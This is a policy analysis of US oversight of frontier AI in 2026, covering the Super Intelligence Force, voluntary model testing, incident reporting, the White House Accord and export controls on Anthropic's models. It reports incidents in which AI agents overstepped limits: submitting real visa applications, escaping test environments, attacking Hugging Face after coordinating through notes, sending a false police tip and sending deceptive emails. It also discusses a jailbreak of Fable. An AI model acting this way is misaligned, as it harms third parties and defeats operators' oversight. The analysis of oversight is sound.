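According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, the Force has a fairly modest assignment. It is to study the risks of AI, review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve the federal response using powers agencies already have. Officials expected industry to remain the main manager of the risks. The Force can extend its work beyond 120 days or hand its functions to an agency.

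According to Stan, the 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting. The report would then be due on 12 February 2027, 11 days later than if the count began with Trump's announcement. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority and no budget. But its members are much better placed than those of an advisory committee, because several run agencies with their own powers. Ferguson, for example, runs the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped from their test environments. A company could decline a request from the Force, but refusing a formal FTC demand for documents can lead to a court case.

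Other departments have started to organise around the Force. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who try to compromise or misuse American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Federal prosecutors can bring charges, which neither the Force nor the institute can do. But the announcement focuses on people who misuse AI, not on developers whose agents cause harm without instruction.

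The leaders have hinted at different recommendations. Kupor told CNBC on 12 October that the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work, MeriTalk reported. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance. He also argued that slowing AI development would not stop other countries from continuing. Five days later, in an interview covered by MeriTalk (2026), Clayton described the government as "the cop on the beat". The Force was considering whether to make incident reporting mandatory. Such a requirement would need a legal basis, which the Force cannot supply itself.

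### Reporting incidents

The Force's first case involved visa applications. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode.

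The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. At its October meeting, it put Michael in charge of designing a system for doing so, which is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued the next day deals with a narrower problem. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. The visa applications fit that definition well. If the agent had instead followed instructions that a criminal had hidden in a web page, that would not in itself count as a control incident, because an adversary would have directed it. The distinction matters for choosing a fix, because an agent that obeys strangers needs better protection from them, while one that oversteps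 its limits without prompting may need different training.

The guidance also covers near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents. Hoefer argues that these are valuable because a collection of them can show which controls keep failing. Near-misses are also easier to hide than incidents, because outsiders are not harmed and may never hear of them.

A reporting rule works only if the developer notices the problem. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring of the model would have saved about two months, while an order to disclose immediately would have saved only days.

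Mandatory reporting can also miss incidents. California requires developers to report some incidents, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that state officials said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did not meet the threshold. Michael will have to carefully define what counts as an incident, whether or not reporting is compulsory.

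Companies also have good reason to keep quiet. A candid report might record which safeguard failed and when the engineers first knew, and a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer could use that against the company. In mid-November the Force apparently tried to reduce this risk by advising federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. This comes from *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article by the software vendor Emergent that gives inconsistent dates for the meeting, so its details may be unreliable.

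If the account is right, the advice is a reasonable experiment with an obvious limit. A federal agency can promise not to penalise a company, but it cannot promise this for a state attorney general or somebody the agent has harmed. The agencies can also reject the advice, and by early December none seems to have announced that it had accepted it. The FTC's decision will be the most interesting because its chairman helps lead the Force and is investigating two of the companies most likely to benefit.

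### What happens to the advice

Committees have been most useful where officials already wanted to act but lacked technical knowledge or industry's cooperation. For example, three agencies had decided to write the guidance on agent incidents, and the consortium's members knew how such agents behave in practice. Meetings can also produce commitments that no single agency could easily negotiate. Reuters reported that the Force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord on 3 December, and that they agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

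The same bodies have little power when a company or an official does not want to cooperate. No member of the President's Council has the power to inspect a rival's incident logs, and the consortium cannot make a developer follow guidance that its members helped improve. If a signatory misses the January deadline, the Force can complain publicly or ask one of its members to use an agency's powers, but it cannot impose a penalty.

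Advice also takes time, and a committee's members may be dismissed before they finish. The acting Secretary who ended the Homeland Security board's memberships in January 2025 also dismissed the outside members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacking incidents. They never finished their investigation of how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

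## The objection that cooperation is voluntary

The institute cannot make developers hand over a model, and officials are free to ignore their advisers. Many critics conclude that the arrangement will fail when the public needs it most. Their case is strong, but it depends on what "voluntary" means.

### What "voluntary" means

Cooperation with the institute is voluntary because a developer that declines to share a model faces no legal penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. Refusing can still be difficult. American film studios, for example, do not have to submit their films for a rating, but many cinemas won't show an unrated film, so the big studios nearly always submit them.

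Ropes & Gray (2026) expected the June 2026 order to create similar pressure, because voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to "harden into de facto standards of care" and a company that stays out may damage its reputation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Some developers of open models had no clear way to join the scheme and feared losing customers to "government-approved" closed models.

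Some people object that developers can refuse to cooperate, and others that developers can't realistically refuse. Both may be right about different companies. A developer that sells to banks and federal agencies has a lot to lose by refusing, while one that gives its models away has much less.

A developer that cooperates voluntarily still has some legal duties. It may decline to answer a tester's question, but knowingly giving a federal agency a false answer on an important point can be a crime.

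### The argument

The objection has four premises:

1. The institute sees only what a developer chooses to show it.
2. The developer can shorten, narrow or end that access.
3. Nobody has to act on what the testers find.
4. Access matters most when the developer has the most reason to withhold it.

Therefore, the institute's testing cannot assure the public that a new model is safe to release.

The first three premises describe the legal position and are essentially correct. Transformer stated the third in July 2026, when it pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to the institute. The argument also needs the fourth premise, which is a claim about motives, because the institute's lack of power would hardly matter if developers never wanted to hide anything important.

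The conclusion would be true even if testing were compulsory, because no test of a model's capabilities and safeguards can show that releasing it is safe. The objection is more interesting as a claim that voluntary tests give the public much less assurance than the same tests would if developers could not refuse them.

### How much developers show

Five large developers have signed testing agreements, so the institute can expect to see at least some models from most American frontier developers. These companies have commercial reasons to take part. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that rigorous testing was "essential to building trust and confidence" in advanced AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. But signing an agreement does not commit a company to submitting every model. It could share four models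 in a year and withhold the fifth, and outsiders would probably not notice.

A better reply to the first premise is that developers may share more by choice than a law would require. Biden's 2023 order provided for compulsory reports but not for access to the models, which AISI got by agreement. Anthropic later gave testers the scores from its filters, which few legislators would have thought to ask for. A company's lawyers might respond to a legal duty by handing over only what the statute lists, while engineers who want help finding holes in their safeguards have a reason to share anything useful.

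This reply holds for developers that want the help, but voluntary cooperation offers no protection against a developer that doesn't. A legal minimum would not stop willing developers from sharing more than it requires.

### Whether they keep showing it

No large developer appears to have publicly withdrawn from testing. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements with the institute under a president who had revoked the order that led to its creation. The Associated Press reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, which a company planning to withdraw from testing would be unlikely to do.

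Still, OpenAI risks little by supporting a body it can refuse. The company may also prefer the institute to an intelligence agency, or to a different regulator in every state. A developer can also reduce access without withdrawing. If it gives the testers 20 days with one model and five with the next, only the developer and the institute will know.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Developers do repair flaws that testers find, as Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2025. UK AISI's experience also suggests that a testing body can have influence without legal power. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, but it works closely with other parts of the British government. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. That count may understate what CAISI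 found, because the developers chose what to include and some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

UK AISI has more than three times the US institute's staff and roughly six to eight times its budget, depending on whether one counts the US institute's temporary loan. Some of the US institute's weakness therefore comes from its lack of money and political standing, and it could have more influence even if testing stayed voluntary. But it still could not overrule a developer that had decided to go ahead.

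### When developers have reason to hide something

The fourth premise is too simple, because developers can have two kinds of bad news. The first is that a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A developer has good reasons to share this, since officials can help protect likely targets and the company will look responsible if something goes wrong later. Anthropic talked to officials about Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gave the government GPT-5.5 before release, whereas a secretive company would have kept quiet about models this capable.

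The second kind is news that reflects badly on the company itself. Its agents may have escaped from a test, for example, or thieves may be able to copy its model weights. The premise is much more plausible here, because disclosure can lead to lawsuits and delay a launch while a rival releases its own model.

If developers even occasionally withhold models from testing, the absence of a warning can become much less reassuring. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. If every developer has to submit its model, the tests catch 8 dangerous models and miss 2. The public then hears no warning about 92 models, of which 2, or about 2%, are dangerous.

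If the developers of five of the ten dangerous models refuse testing, the tests catch four of the other five and miss one. The public then has no warning about 96 models, of which six (about 6%) are dangerous. The tests are as good as before, but the remaining risk is almost three times as high as when all ten are tested.

If the institute published a list of the models it had tested, customers could avoid the five that were missing, and only one of the 91 that passed would be dangerous. Buyers might then start to treat silence as bad news, which would give every company with a decent product a reason to speak up. Economists call this process "unravelling". In practice the signal would be less clear, since a developer in a hurry might skip testing for a harmless model. But a list would penalize refusal without making testing compulsory.

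### Pressure from customers, insurers, courts and Congress

Defenders of voluntary testing can also argue that others will punish a developer that refuses, but customers can do this only if they know who refused. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 without explanation. The White House also has not published the framework for covered frontier models. A hospital choosing between two models therefore cannot easily find out which of them government testers have examined.

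Insurers are better placed to ask questions. Before covering a bank that relies on an AI agent, for example, an insurer could demand proof that outsiders had tested the agent, or charge more without it. Insurers would probably favour tests that predict ordinary claims, such as lost data or faulty payments, over tests for rare disasters that no insurer could afford to cover.

Courts could press developers to cooperate through the standard of care that Ropes & Gray mention. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable precautions. If five rivals had shared their models with the government, a developer that refused would have to justify its refusal. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the victim has to show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. A developer could also use a short, superficial test as evidence that it had been careful.

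The threat of legislation may have helped produce the agreements of May 2026, which came a day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory reviews. That threat seems to have faded since. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the White House kept its framework voluntary when it finished it in August, even though AI agents had broken into companies' systems only weeks earlier. Developers have less reason to volunteer for testing if they don't expect Congress or the President to impose it.

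### Day nine of ten

Suppose a developer gives the institute a new model on 1 March 2027. The testers have it for ten days, and the company plans to release it on 11 March. On 9 March they find that the model can take over the control software of a simulated water plant. It has succeeded in two of 12 attempts, each lasting ten hours. Even with five copies of the simulation running at once, the testers can finish only about ten more attempts before their access ends.

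The institute may warn the company and other agencies, and it may ask for another week and a corrected version to test. The company does not have to agree to either request.

The company may postpone the release or begin with a few customers it trusts. It may argue, perhaps correctly, that the simulation was unrealistic. It may write a filter overnight and launch on time without letting the testers try to get around it. Or it may release the model unchanged. In every case, it could truthfully announce that government scientists had tested the model before its release.

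The overnight filter is probably the most tempting choice, because it lets the company respond to the finding and keep its launch date. It may well stop the exact attack the testers used, but neither side would know whether it stops a reworded version, so the testers need to test again.

They could get one after the launch, since the 2026 agreements also cover tests of released models. But if the filter fails, criminals could find out as soon as the institute does.

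The company also chose when the ten days would start. If it had shared the model on 1 February, the same discovery on day nine would have left a month for repairs. The company may not have meant any harm, since engineers often finish after the marketing department has fixed the release date. But a late start makes a delay more expensive just when the testers are most likely to ask for one.

### The commitments of 2023

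The White House has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies before. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders red-team their models, to work toward sharing information about dangers with governments, to protect their weights and to report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. They stayed in place after Biden's executive order was revoked, but the White House never set up a way to check whether companies were keeping them.

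In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The results for particular promises are more informative:

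| What the company promised to do | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Have outsiders red-team its models | 8 |
| Red-team its models itself | 7 |
| Publish its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also serves as advertising, but far fewer published the results of safety tests. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were credited with sharing information with the government, through their agreements with AISI. Google and Microsoft had also promised in July 2023 to share information, but they did not sign testing agreements until May 2026. All 16 companies belonged to the institute's consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used it to give the government non-public information.

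A company scored zero on a question if it had kept the promise without publishing any evidence, so an average of 53% does not mean that the companies broke half their promises. This matters most for the security of model weights, where some secrecy is sensible. The average score for that commitment was 17% if Palantir earned no marks and 23% if it earned full marks, and the paper is inconsistent about which is correct. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they had no models that produced either.

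The study also does not show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The 2023 commitments are therefore fairly weak evidence that promises alone change what companies do, and stronger evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a vague promise when nobody has to report on it.

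### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that AI had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was still under discussion.

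After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public check the results. The Accord suits its signatories reasonably well, since all six develop AI models. The 2023 commitments, by contrast, also asked companies that mostly didn't develop models to protect model weights.

The Accord is much less precise. The signatories promised "robust" internal controls, but the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does not define the word. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or set a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards and best practices themselves. They may write sensible rules because they know the technology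 better than anyone else, but they also have a reason to make the rules lenient, since the rules will apply to them.

The public cannot easily check the results either. A day before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) had criticised the industry for relying on its own evaluations and on assessors that developers choose. The Accord adds more auditors of this kind. None of its four layers requires a company to publish an auditor's report or send it to the government. By 8 November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press.

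The meeting on 3 December brought some improvement, because the companies accepted deadlines. Reuters reported that they agreed to form internal oversight teams and announce how they would put their internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. In January anyone will be able to check whether the six announcements exist, but checking whether the controls work will take much longer and require access to the companies.

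The Accord partly answers the third premise, that nobody has to act on a finding. Each company promised that an independent committee of its board would make sure that problems were fixed. The promise carries no legal penalty, but if a committee ignored an auditor's warning, the victims of a later accident could use that warning in court. The directors would then find it hard to claim that they had not known.

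The first premise is unaffected, because the information goes to the board, not the institute. A board also has an incentive to let a release go ahead, since a delay can be expensive for shareholders.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the Accord as a balance between regulation and room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

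The Accord gave companies little to experiment with, which weakens Narayanan's point. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the signatories were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. A company can honour such an agreement without changing much. The signatories conceded that it might one day "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle" AI, so they had little reason to expect such laws soon.

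### Who found out first in the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The companies largely decided what to tell the public and when, so the timing of their disclosures is a reasonable test of voluntary openness.

In OpenAI's case, the victim disclosed the attack first, when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been targeted a few days earlier. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. Nolan reported that OpenAI's researchers later traced the behaviour to early May, when agents stuck on difficult tasks began leaving notes for one another. The warning signs had therefore been in OpenAI's systems for about two months before the attack.

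The institute could easily have missed the notes even with a generous testing agreement, because they came from agents working inside OpenAI, and testers usually examine a model separately. Nolan points out that proposals for governing AI have often overlooked how companies use unreleased models internally. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm a model does during development.

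Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, from tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta followed in the first week of August. There were three disclosures in about three weeks, so the first may have put pressure on the other companies to come forward. There is also a more ordinary explanation for Meta's disclosure. An outside contractor, Irregular, had set up the test incorrectly, and it described the mistake as the same type that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic's disclosure would have shown people what to look for in other tests.

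Where the dates are known, more of the delay came from companies not noticing incidents than from companies concealing them. OpenAI identified its agents only after Hugging Face announced the attack. Most of the delay over the false tip to the Philadelphia police also came before Anthropic noticed the tip. These cases support the first premise, because a developer cannot show the institute a problem it hasn't noticed. They provide less evidence about the fourth premise, because an incident that a company successfully hid would not be on the public record.

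In July, during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It disclosed the episode by early August and said it was building new network controls and monitoring its tests in real time.

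## Who can stop a model's release

Developers can refuse to cooperate with the institute, but in the summer of 2026 the federal government twice held up a model that its developer wanted to sell. The institute made neither decision. Understanding its role requires separating legal power over a release from influence, the ability to change what officials or the developer choose to do. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had no legal power over Anthropic's products in June 2026, but two of them went offline the day after he raised a concern with the White House.

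### How Anthropic's models went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government did not object.

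Some officials were already uneasy about Mythos. The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House said it had learned that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, and that it first threatened controls a couple of weeks before imposing them. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that suspected Chinese access was also part of the motive for the June export limits. Anthropic said that officials had never raised this with the company, although a source close to it confirmed that it had cut off a foreign telecommunications firm at the government's request.

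On Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else, Jassy mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

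Accounts differ on what happened on Friday 12 June. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* cites a senior White House official who said that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and imposed controls as a last resort. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposing the controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

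Lutnick had the legal power but was acting at President Trump's direction, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The official also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick back when he realised the letter would force the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

No interagency review preceded the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI therefore had no formal opportunity to tell Lutnick whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the controls.

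### What brought them back

By Sunday 14 June Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington, but two days later the talks were at an impasse. Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem. According to the US official, CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough, so the company made more.

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic started restoring public access to Fable the next day.

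The main technical change was a new filter for the behaviour Amazon had reported. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity.

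It is much less clear that the jailbreak was dangerous. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked Fable the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion and chose who saw the report. But other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

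The best argument for the government's caution is that a small flaw in a model's safeguards matters more when the model is stronger. An administration official told Axios that officials did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it mattered little that a weaker model could do what Fable did in Amazon's test, because the same flaw might expose abilities that the weaker model lacked, though nobody has published evidence that it did.

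### Whether the institute was peripheral

Transformer described CAISI as "only peripherally involved" in the decisions on Anthropic's models and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It attributed the export controls to a struggle among people with access to the President. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but neither the briefing nor his staff's recent tests seem to have affected the outcome much.

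The decision to impose the controls fits that description. A company gave the warning that moved the White House, and Bessent, Lutnick and Trump acted on it. Even the effort to reopen access depended partly on politics. Susie Wiles, the President's chief of staff, had not usually dealt with AI policy day to day, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but Transformer reported that she and Bessent pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic.

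The description fits the lifting of the controls less well. If the US official is right, CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first repairs and the company had to improve them. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not mention CAISI, but its opinion mattered much more than usual during those two weeks because Anthropic could not sell the model until Lutnick was satisfied.

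Anthropic also describes a role for CAISI, in terms more flattering to the company. It says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is compatible with the official's account if CAISI thought the safeguards were good overall but wanted this particular hole closed. Outsiders can't check, because CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments.

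### How an export control stops a domestic product

Lutnick used what trade lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports, rather than writing a rule for a whole industry. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

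Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help foreign military intelligence services.

The US government treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person is in the United States. This is known as a "deemed export". The letter therefore covered a French student in Ohio as well as a bank in Paris, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody.

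A developer that already checked its customers' passports could have kept serving Americans. An export control also does not stop a company's American staff from training a model or using it internally, so it would be a poor remedy for agents that escape during a developer's own tests. It has little force once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the export regulations largely exempt published software.

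It is also unclear whether the law covers chatbots. Anthropic's weights stay on its servers or those of its cloud providers, and a customer in Paris receives only an answer. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company that answers a prompt has exported anything. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible but the facts unclear. The digital rights group EFF objected on free speech grounds, since American courts have treated computer code as protected expression.

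The procedure is also open to challenge. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler replied in July that Commerce had not needed an interagency review. No court appears to have ruled on the matter, and a court may never do so now that the controls are gone.

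Anthropic obeyed the order before disputing it. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, and a person who wilfully breaks export control law can go to prison for up to 20 years. A legally doubtful order can therefore be very effective for a few weeks, long enough to ruin a product launch.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month before its launch. On Wednesday 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy that Kratsios runs, had asked OpenAI to restrict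 the launch. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the same day Lutnick restored trusted partners' access to Mythos, it released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had known it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer. Altman wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

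CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. CAISI's results are not public, and it is unclear whether OpenAI changed the model because of them.

A White House official rejected the phrase "green light" and said that no such permission "is required or granted". This is legally correct. OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without breaking any rule, and it described its cooperation as voluntary. But two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company accepted the arrangement as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests that OpenAI expected a refusal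 to delay the model for longer.

Here, too, the institute played little part in the decision to stop and a larger one in the decision to proceed. Its tests are the only technical work that Axios's source named between the limited launch and the full one. But two White House offices had made the request, and it was up to them and Lutnick to decide when they were satisfied. CAISI may have persuaded them that the model was safe enough, or they may have been ready to allow the full launch anyway.

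### Other powers that bind

The government can refuse to buy from a developer. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The order came out of a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which also led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon. Losing the government as a customer is expensive, but Anthropic still released Mythos in April and Fable in June. The loss would do much more harm to a smaller company that depended on federal contracts.

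The FTC, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer advertised safeguards that it knew did not work, the FTC could take it to court or negotiate a binding settlement. A settlement can require a company to delete its models. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models that it had built from its users' pictures. But the FTC has no procedure for clearing a model before release, and its cases usually take months or years, so it is better able to punish a reckless release than to prevent it.

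Criminal law is even slower and depends on intent. Federal hacking law punishes people who deliberately break into computers. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network without being told to, prosecutors would struggle to show that an employee of the developer intended it. The threat of prosecution works better when it backs up a clear order, as in Lutnick's letter.

The institute's findings could help an agency that has these powers. For example, they could show the FTC that a safeguard did not work as advertised. The agency would still decide whether to act.

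### The model OpenAI shelved itself

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In OpenAI's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do.

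No public evidence shows that a government test contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. The institute may have examined the model under its agreement with OpenAI, but OpenAI reportedly shelved it because of the company's own testing. The review set up under the June executive order could easily have missed the problem, because its threshold is based on hacking ability. A model can exceed its authority without hacking anything, for example by deleting somebody else's files when asked to tidy a folder.

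OpenAI did face outside pressure. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the FTC was investigating the company. Still, the case shows the advantages a developer has over any government office. The developer can find a fault long before launch and hold back the product without a legal argument about what counts as an export.

A voluntary delay is weak because the developer can end it alone. OpenAI can release GPT-6.1 Astra whenever it decides that the fault is fixed or tolerable, and competitors can still launch models with the same fault. By contrast, Anthropic could not bring Fable back until Lutnick withdrew his letter.

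### Speed and standards

The two cases from summer 2026 can be read as proof that the government has power over frontier models and can use it quickly when it wants to. It took Fable and Mythos off the market the day after Jassy's warning, without a new law, and it got OpenAI to limit a launch just by asking. By the end of the dispute, Anthropic had also promised staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for their tests, both of which the institute needs.

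Officials may instead have made these decisions without a settled standard, and the details of the Anthropic case support this reading. Press accounts said that officials at first wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think are currently impossible for any model. They later accepted a repair that blocked one technique in more than 99% of cases. They may have had good technical reasons for settling for less, but they did not publish any, so the next developer cannot tell how good its safeguards have to be. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

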